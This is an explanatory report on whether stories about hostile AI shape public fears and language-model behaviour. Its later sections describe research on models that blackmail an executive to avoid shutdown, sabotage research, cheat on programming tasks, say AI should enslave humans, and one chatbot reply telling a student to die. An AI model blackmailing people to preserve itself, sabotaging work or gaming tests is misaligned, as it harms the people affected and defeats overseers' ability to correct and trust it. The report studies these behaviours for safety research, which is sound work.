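Americans share some of the fictional machines' complaints about humans. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Fifty-five per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change. These are the dangers that Colossus and the makers of the 2008 *The Day the Earth Stood Still* had in mind. People who already think humans may destroy themselves will probably find such a machine's accusation plausible, whatever they think of the punishment.

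### Why watching and fearing may go together

Some researchers have asked people about both their viewing and their beliefs. In 2022, for example, Karim Nader and colleagues published a study of how Americans' understanding of AI relates to entertainment media. Surveys like this can show whether people who watch more films about AI are more afraid of it, but not whether the films caused the fear.

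One difficulty is that something else may cause both. Suppose that 400 people in a group of 1,000 follow technology news closely, and that 60 per cent of them worry about AI, however many films they have seen. Of the 600 who don't follow the news, 30 per cent worry, again regardless of films. The people who follow the news also happen to like science fiction:

| | Have seen many AI films | Have seen few |
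|---|---|---|
| Follow technology news | 300 people, 180 worried | 100 people, 60 worried |
| Don't follow it | 150 people, 45 worried | 450 people, 135 worried |
| Everyone | 450 people, 225 worried (50%) | 550 people, 195 worried (35%) |

In this example, 50 per cent of frequent viewers are worried, compared with 35 per cent of others, even though the films have no effect on anybody. A researcher who also asked about news could discover this by comparing people within each row. But something nobody asked about, such as a generally anxious temperament, might still produce the same kind of gap.

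Public fear of AI may also influence films. People who already worry about AI may choose films that take their worry seriously, and studios make films about what frightens the public. Baker cites the popular culture scholars Jack Nachbar and Kevin Lause, who argue that the more something reflects its audience's beliefs and values, the more popular it becomes. If they are right, *M3GAN* succeeded partly because parents were already uneasy about giving children clever devices. Baker's view that popular culture both reflects and shapes people is more plausible than the view that it does only one or the other, but a single survey can't separate the two effects.

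A survey could also miss a real effect. Nearly every adult in the United States knows roughly what happens in *The Terminator*, including people who have never watched it. If the story has made all of them slightly more afraid of AI, a survey will show no difference between viewers and non-viewers.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By this September, the figure had risen to 61 per cent for liberals but was 44 per cent for conservatives. Liberals might have started watching many more films about AI than conservatives did, but both groups had access to the same films throughout, and politics and news are much likelier explanations for the gap.

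Films could still explain part of the fear that both groups shared in 2023. They may supply a picture of disaster that people recall when the news gives them a reason to. This year, the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its September results with a mention of recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and The Express Tribune connected the other September poll to warnings from people in the industry. Yet the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell only from 55 to 53 per cent between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. If months of alarming news about real machines changed that opinion so little, one more film about an imaginary machine probably wouldn't change it much either. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different stories, as some have done in experiments.

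### Differences between countries

People in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future, a finding that the polling company Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

This counts against the theory that Hollywood causes most of the fear. American blockbusters earn much of their money abroad, and audiences in poorer countries have also seen films like Avengers: Age of Ultron. If seeing such films were enough to make people afraid, fear should be more evenly spread. It also counts against the opposite theory, that people fear AI because they have met it only in films and will relax once they have used it, since the countries with the most daily users are among the most worried.

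However, wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. More of their people have office jobs that AI might take, and people who are already comfortable may feel they have more to lose from a big change. People in fast-growing economies may have seen new technology improve life within a few years. A pattern among countries also needn't hold among the people in them. In a rich country, the people who use AI daily could be the least worried, while the many who don't use it are very worried.

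In a 2007 study of 467 people from seven countries, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that the Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and that the Americans were the most positive. Japan often comes up in this debate because its best-known fictional robots, such as Astro Boy, are kind, and growing up with such stories is supposed to make Japanese people trust machines more. About half of the study's participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries. Japanese fiction is also less uniformly friendly to robots than the stereotype implies. Besides *Mobile Fighter G Gundam*, Japanese viewers in the 1990s could watch *Casshan: Robot Hunter*, an animated series in which the chief robot sets out to exterminate humans to save the Earth.

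## Whether stories change beliefs: experiments from 2004 to 2026

Researchers can test whether films make people afraid of AI by assigning viewers to films at random, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Few have done this with stories about AI. A review of science fiction and attitudes to AI by Ma'rof (2024) covers only nine studies of any kind, published between 2011 and 2023. The experiments so far suggest that a label or picture borrowed from a film hardly changes people's opinions of AI, though direct warnings seem to have more effect. Nobody appears to have tested a story in which a machine condemns humanity.

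### How a story could change a belief

People who are absorbed in a story may stop questioning it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues distinguish between getting caught up in the events (*transportation*) and identifying with a character. If absorption matters most, the most gripping films should change beliefs most, and viewers' beliefs should move towards those of the characters they side with. Most viewers of *The Matrix* side with Neo and Morpheus, so they should leave more afraid of machines but no more convinced that humans are a virus.

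A story's setting may also affect how much it persuades. Appel and colleagues describe research by Rapp and others in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less when the story was fantastical. A near-future film like *I, Robot* should therefore persuade people more than one in which a robot lifts a city into the sky.

Another explanation is ease of recall. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge the likelihood of something by how easily an example comes to mind. Films can supply examples of things that nobody has experienced. A grant proposal listed on Grantome names *Jaws* and *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power station, as films that may have changed how people saw a risk. If this explanation is right, viewers of *Age of Ultron* should think a robot attack more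 likely just after the film and less likely as the memory fades. They don't need to form a view about the robots' motives, because a robot army looks much the same whether it hates people or wants their land.

The communication researcher George Gerbner argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television presents it. If films work the same way, a single film would have almost no effect, but viewers would absorb what many films have in common. Few films about AI show a machine condemning the whole human race, so years of watching them should teach people to expect rebellion more than condemnation. An experiment that lasts one afternoon would not detect such a gradual effect.

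### Killer robots and pictures of Ultron

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in a 2018 study, which they summarise on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked all participants which of a list of hit films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

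Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference in the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions. It also fits the recall explanation, since people can only be reminded of films they have seen. But researchers who look at several groups will sometimes find an effect in one by chance, and Young and Carpenter call this one strong without giving its size.

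Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. In an earlier test, Carpenter found that people were no more likely to support a ban on the weapons when the campaign for it had "killer robots" in its name. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it."

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI. Some also saw pictures of either virtual assistants such as Siri, two real household robots, or Ultron with a Terminator and the Skynet logo. Participants read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, one saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning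 AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

The pictures alone made no clear difference, but the sentences made a small one. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a gap of about a sixth of the usual spread in opinions. Neither average was clearly different from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence.

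The pictures mattered slightly more in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Ultron and Skynet with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful one. This gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the lowest and highest of sixteen combinations. The interaction between picture and sentence accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in opinion.

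Bingaman and colleagues suggest that some people may not have understood the pictures without a sentence explaining them. A picture of Ultron also leaves out his argument. The experiment shows that a film villain can make a warning a little more effective, but seeing a villain briefly in a picture is very different from watching him for two hours.

### A whole film about a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about three journalists who meet a man building a time machine. The students who watched *Robot & Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, than those who watched the other film. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points.

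The students who saw the film were hardly more willing to use such a robot, however. The difference was 0.16 points just after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, which could easily be chance. With so few students, only a difference of about half a point or more would have stood out from chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Appel and colleagues argue that the film also worked indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted better with their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomised only the film, so the relationships between clarity, fit with values and willingness are correlations. Appel and colleagues also point out that understanding a technology better can put people off it.

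Students found the two films almost equally absorbing, and the effect of *Robot & Frank* did not depend on how absorbed they were. This counts slightly against the absorption explanation, though 56 people is a small sample for testing it.

A film about a hostile machine might work in a similar way. It might give viewers a clear, lasting and quite possibly wrong idea of what dangerous AI would be like, without changing what they want done about it. But *Robot & Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues expect that stories about dangerous technology might have more negative effects.

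### An environmental disaster film

The best evidence on public fear concerns *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and causes a sudden ice age. The film has no hostile machine, but it blames people for ruining the climate, so it can help show whether the environmental part of the trope affects audiences.

For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61 per cent of viewers gave the same answer both times, 26 per cent became more concerned and 12 per cent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so the film seems to have made people uneasy about the environment in general. But viewers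 thought they were slightly less likely than before to experience climate change in their own lifetime.

In Germany, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, also found that the film made climate change seem less likely. They asked 1,118 cinema-goers in six cities how probable a change in the global climate was:

| Answer | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 42% | 26% |
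| Rather probable | 49% | 63% |
| Rather improbable | 8% | 11% |
| Very improbable | 1% | 1% |

Reusswig and colleagues think the film confused viewers who had expected slow warming, because it showed a sudden freeze. It did not make them give up. When asked for the film's main message, 82 per cent chose saving the climate to avoid a disaster, and about 10 per cent chose "nobody can do anything".

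Films about AI could backfire in the same way. Someone who learns to picture AI risk as a robot that despises humanity, and finds the robot absurd, may decide the risk is absurd too. A film like *Age of Ultron* could make some viewers less worried about AI, and surveys that measure only increases in fear would miss this effect.

Leiserowitz's article about his American research, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83 per cent of people who saw the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of people who didn't. He concludes that films can have a social impact "at scale". He controlled for demographic and political differences between the groups, but people who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to see it. In Germany, 36 per cent of viewers said they came partly because the climate interested them, but in Norwich only 5 per cent gave an interest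 in climate or environmental films as a reason.

Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern among all Americans by only about one point, because only a tenth of them saw it. Gallup found that 34 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about the environment in March 2003 and 35 per cent in March 2005. Other events may also have affected these figures, but they show no sign that the film changed national opinion much. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz's journal article, reports that many Americans said they were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it, whether or not they had seen the film. Polls about extinction from AI show a similar pattern.

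Nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned 149 viewers about four weeks later and found that their views on the probability of climate change had partly reverted. Lowe and colleagues held discussions with eleven viewers after a month, and the urge to act had weakened. "The feelings fade," one said. Another compared the film with the horror film *28 Days Later*, which had left them wondering for about a month how to protect their family from zombies, so a vivid story can evidently occupy someone for weeks without persuading them that it could happen.

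The British and German studies also had no comparison group. Reusswig and colleagues say they lacked the time and money for one. Without a comparison group, some of the changes may have come from participants answering the same questions twice in one evening, or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

### Warnings without a story, 2026

Critics have long worried that describing AI in human terms misleads people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 718 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Each participant read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. About half read a version with human-like wording. For example, they read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read about "the mechanisms behind them".

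The wording had little or no immediate effect. Hou and colleagues measured opinions on thirteen questions, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people could lose control of it. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve questions and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues' results on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This ratio, a *Bayes factor*, measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result on testing is less secure, because participants answered different questions about it before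 and after reading, and Hou and colleagues did not compare the change with any other group's. The evidence was inconclusive on whether views changed about losing control of AI, the belief closest to the plots of these films.

A frightening message therefore seems to matter more than whether an article says AI "thinks" or "has mechanisms". If the same is true of films, Agent Smith's disgust may affect audiences less than the fields of human bodies do. But changing a few verbs in an article anthropomorphizes AI much less than giving a machine Hugo Weaving's face and voice.

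Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed questions and objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

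The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The median jumped because people chose from broad bands, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, ranked from lowest to highest, so it stays the same until enough people move up to put the 45th answer in the next band. It then rises by 20 points at once.

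People who had previously heard only a little about the argument raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to show much about experts.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Before Soares spoke, the respondents' median risk estimate was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. They had no comparison group, such as people who attended a different talk that evening. The results suggest that a direct argument can raise some people's estimates without a villain or a plot, but they don't show how it would affect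 people who would not have attended.

### The missing experiment

These studies can't show whether a fictional machine's condemnation of humanity affects what audiences believe. The tests with films and pictures either left out the machine's argument or had no hostile machine, and the 2026 warnings were not fiction. To find out, researchers would need to give different people versions of the same story that differ only in the machine's reason for killing.

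They could make a new half-hour film, since most people already know Skynet and Ultron, and shoot it in four versions with the same cast, deaths and ending:

| Version | Why people die |
|---|---|
| Verdict | An AI decides that humans are destroying life on Earth and must go |
| Indifference | The AI needs land and electricity for its task and doesn't care what happens to people |
| Human order | A person tells the AI to attack |
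| No AI | A natural disaster causes the same destruction |

Comparing the verdict version with the one without AI would show how the story affects beliefs about AI, and comparing the verdict and indifference versions would show what the condemnation adds. Viewers would estimate how likely an AI disaster is and say what they think would cause one. They would also say how much they worry about the environment and whether they agree that humans are a disease of the planet, since the machine might persuade some of them.

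Half of each group could then read a short argument that an indifferent AI might be dangerous. If people who saw the verdict version were more likely to dismiss the argument as science fiction, the trope would be making a real warning harder to believe.

The results would also help separate the explanations. If ease of recall matters most, all three AI versions should raise fear by about the same amount, and the effect should be smaller when researchers ask again one month and six months later. If absorption matters more, the verdict version should change beliefs about an AI's motives, especially among the most absorbed viewers. To test long-run exposure, researchers would have to assign people a film a week for several months, or follow teenagers for years.

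The experiment would need many people because the effects are probably small. A common rule of thumb gives the number for each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread of opinion, and n is the number of people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. For an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found between their two sentences, d is 0.17 and n is about 550. Appel and colleagues had about 28 students in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects more than four times as large. A study with four groups of 550 would need 2,200 people, or about 3,300 if a third dropped out before the last questionnaire. Paying 3,300 people $16.50 each, as Hou and colleagues did, would cost about $54,000, and making the films would add to that.

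## Language models trained on stories about hostile AI, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can test how writing about AI affects a language model by training several copies from scratch, removing most of that writing from one copy's training data, adding more of it to another's, and comparing how the copies behave. Such experiments suggest that writing about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior. They don't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, and none of the main ones tested stories in which a machine condemns humanity.

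### How a story could reach a model's behaviour

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text, which requires predicting what a detective would do next in a novel or what HAL would do next in the script of *2001*. By the end of this stage, it can write in the voice of a nurse, an internet troll or a murderous computer, but it has no settled character. Developers then train it further to behave reliably like a helpful assistant.

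In 2026 Sam Marks and colleagues called this process the *persona selection model*. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, a model learns many personas during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. A model that has learned it is "an AI" may fill in the rest of the character from what people have written about AIs, much of which is about machines that lie, resist being switched off and take over.

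*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a model learns from the internet that powerful AIs tend to be misaligned, and then behaves that way. It suggests filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data, though this might make the model less capable. Such text includes serious warnings as well as thrillers, so if the theory is right, an essay about a paperclip-making AI that is indifferent to humans could do as much harm as a film about Skynet.

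Later training can also leave gaps. A company might train a model thoroughly to behave well in conversation but hardly at all for controlling somebody's email. When it does control email, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

Stories without AI may also influence models. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced particular answers. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), when an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

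### Models trained with and without writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most mentions of AI. They trained others on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well in difficult situations.

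The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always served an instrumental goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to them.

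The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The last column gives results on the main questions after all the models received the same later training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Main questions | Held-out questions | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
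| Ordinary text plus bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples near the end only | 67–74% | 60–68% | 42–43% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that answered at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent is close to chance. The rise to 51 per cent after the bad examples could mean that the model had become more hostile or only that its answers had become more random. The bad examples also made no difference on the held-out questions. Models given the bad examples near the end of training picked the misaligned action well over half the time, even in situations the documents hadn't covered, which is stronger evidence that the examples can do harm.

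Accounts of AIs behaving well had a much larger effect than accounts of AIs behaving badly when the training data included them throughout. They also had a larger effect than filtering out the bad accounts, which suggests that developers would gain more from adding good accounts than from removing bad ones. Adding them lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

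Later training reduced the benefit of the filter from 14 points to 6, but the model trained on good examples was still far ahead. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to plenty of it early on. If so, removing every hostile machine from the training text could make later training less effective.

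### How much of the effect is fiction

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse, but fiction could account for most of the drop or almost none of it, because Tice and colleagues' filter removed far more than fiction. It deleted any document that named a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. Only 32 of the filter's 685 terms were names from science fiction, and the most frequent triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks".

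The filtered model's training data contained so little about AI that it may not have learned how an AI was expected to behave in these situations, which may also explain part of its improvement. On a separate personality test, it scored worse than the ordinary model on traits such as psychopathy, which Tice and colleagues attribute to its answers being closer to random guessing.

Researchers in one study also tried to improve models' behaviour by training them on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI. One rewrite gave Huckleberry Finn a cheerful, steadfast artificial companion. The novels worked much less well than invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because the invented documents closely resembled the test. Novels may be similarly weak at teaching models bad behaviour, but the researchers did not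 test fiction about badly behaved AIs separately.

The experiment has other limits. The models were too small to carry out long tasks, so they only chose between two written options. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model. The questions were about dangers such as deception and power-seeking, so a model's answers could all be misaligned without reflecting any view of humanity.

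### Why Claude blackmailed an imaginary executive

Anthropic studied the same question in a much more capable model, after tests in which its Claude models resorted to blackmail. In the best-known test, Claude reads the emails of an invented company and learns that an executive called Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is about to shut Claude down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose such an affair in up to 96 per cent of trials. The original report, *Agentic misalignment*, explains that the researchers deliberately left models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical means when they had any. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said that the exercise was meant to produce "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

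Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it.
2. Other training, such as practice at useful tasks, had encouraged it as a side effect.
3. The safety training had left a gap, and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the third explanation accounts for most of the misbehaviour. Most of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools on its own. A smaller model misbehaved less after they gave it further training against harmful behaviour, which counts against the first explanation. The result is weaker evidence about the second, because this training focused on safety and left out most of the practice at other tasks.

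A related test gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model partly drops the character it learned in safety training, treats its instructions as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do.

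To change that expectation, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution. In that document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have and asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world." The stories weren't about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests.

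Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Because the model was trained on both, the fall can't be attributed to the stories alone. In another comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the documents, many of them about an AI that handles criticism calmly and sets sensible boundaries. This reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

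### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

The experiments show that stories can make a model behave better, but not that other stories had made it behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they didn't test this. In a post on X, quoted in Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Such text could include news reports, forum posts and AI companies' own warnings.

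A remedy that works doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of the misbehaviour. Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these, with no science fiction, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 per cent to 3 per cent or less. This doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had given too little advice, and the same reasoning can't show that novels were to blame. Examples in which an AI refused to misbehave in situations very like the tests reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Adding the AI's moral reasoning to such examples brought it down to about 3 per cent.

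To find out whether science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a capable model on the same data without science fiction and see whether the blackmail disappeared. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove every trace of science fiction because nonfiction articles often mention Skynet.

Many news reports left out the uncertainty about whether science fiction caused the behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) states that the company "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) has a similar headline, but the article quotes the words "most likely". The technology site Silicon Canals also presented science fiction as a proven cause, but its corrected article of 3 October says that the study gives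 no factual basis for holding novelists responsible.

The correction is right, and novelists would have a good defence even if the theory were true, because Anthropic chose what Claude read and how to train it afterwards. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, likewise attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to discourage it enough, and it doesn't mention science fiction as the source. It also reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. According to Silicon Canals, a footnote gives Sonnet 4.5 as an exception, with a blackmail rate under 1 per cent, and says that later models may have read about the test during pretraining.

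In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, Claude's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reasons that shutdown would stop it from doing so, calls blackmail "an ethical gray area", and decides to use the affair. Staying switched on is a means to its assigned goal, which fits the argument that an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone. Claude makes no accusation against humanity, or even against Kyle. If it was following a film plot, it was one much closer to HAL's than to Agent Smith's or VIKI's.

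### Which characters a model copies

*Story Imprinting*, a study from the research group Truthful AI, examined how an AI assistant picks up the habits of characters in its training stories. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, and then slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

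All the characters in those stories were human. When the researchers tried stories about AIs in preliminary tests, the assistant did not copy the AI characters significantly more than the human ones. This is some evidence against the idea that fictional machines have a special influence on real ones.

A character's resemblance to the assistant mattered more. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. On average, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. Characters with clothing or cups from famous universities also had more influence than otherwise identical characters with items from less famous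 ones.

If pretraining works in the same way, Agent Smith should have little influence on a polite assistant, because he is rude and openly disgusted by people. A guardian such as Mother in *I Am Mother* might have more, since she is patient and helpful and believes she is acting for the best. This is a guess, because the researchers trained their models on thousands of stories they had written for the purpose. When they mixed similar stories into ordinary pretraining text, the characters' habits transferred much more weakly, and any one film or novel is a tiny part of a model's training data.

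### Models that insult or condemn people

In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini produced the best-known real reply that sounds like the trope. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using it for homework about the problems of ageing adults. CBS News printed the reply in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Gemini addressed Reddy as "human", called him a waste of resources and a burden on society, told him "You are a drain on the earth," and asked him to die.

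The reply makes an environmental complaint that Smith might have made, but directs it at one person, beginning with the statement that the message is for "you and only you". Some of the wording may have come from the homework, which was about the elderly, because people often call them a burden on society. Nobody has published an analysis of where the reply came from, so the reply isn't evidence that films were responsible.

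Google explained that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", as quoted in *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*. That explanation is too mild, because the reply made sense and was cruel, and a user who was already suicidal might have taken it seriously. But a single reply is poor evidence that a model has a lasting opinion of anybody. Gemini took no action against Reddy, and nothing suggests that it planned any.

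Researchers have produced hostile statements more reliably. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws they hadn't asked for and didn't know about. Although the code contained no opinions about people, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked about unrelated subjects. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, because training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many others.

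When asked which fictional AIs it admired, the model named Skynet and AM, Harlan Ellison's hate-filled computer. This is the most direct link between the fiction and a hostile model, but the model also expressed admiration for Hitler and Stalin. It seems to have taken on the character of a villain in general, which would explain why it chose villainous AIs.

According to the persona selection model, training a model to secretly give people unsafe code makes it more likely to act like a malicious character in other ways, because such a character would secretly give people unsafe code. A control experiment supports this. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. *Story Imprinting* also reports that another team found features of a malicious persona in a model before its later training, and that these features helped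 to cause emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn hostility to humans from ordinary human writing and that a small amount of unrelated training can bring it out. GPT-4o hardly ever expressed such views before the extra training, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant is hiding them. The hostile model said that AIs were superior to humans, which is closer to the robots' leaflet in *R.U.R.* than to Smith's complaint about what humans do to the planet.

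Training models on accounts of well-behaved AIs may not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues gave their models similar harmful training and found that those already trained on such accounts were not protected. Companies can also cause emergent misalignment by accident. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.
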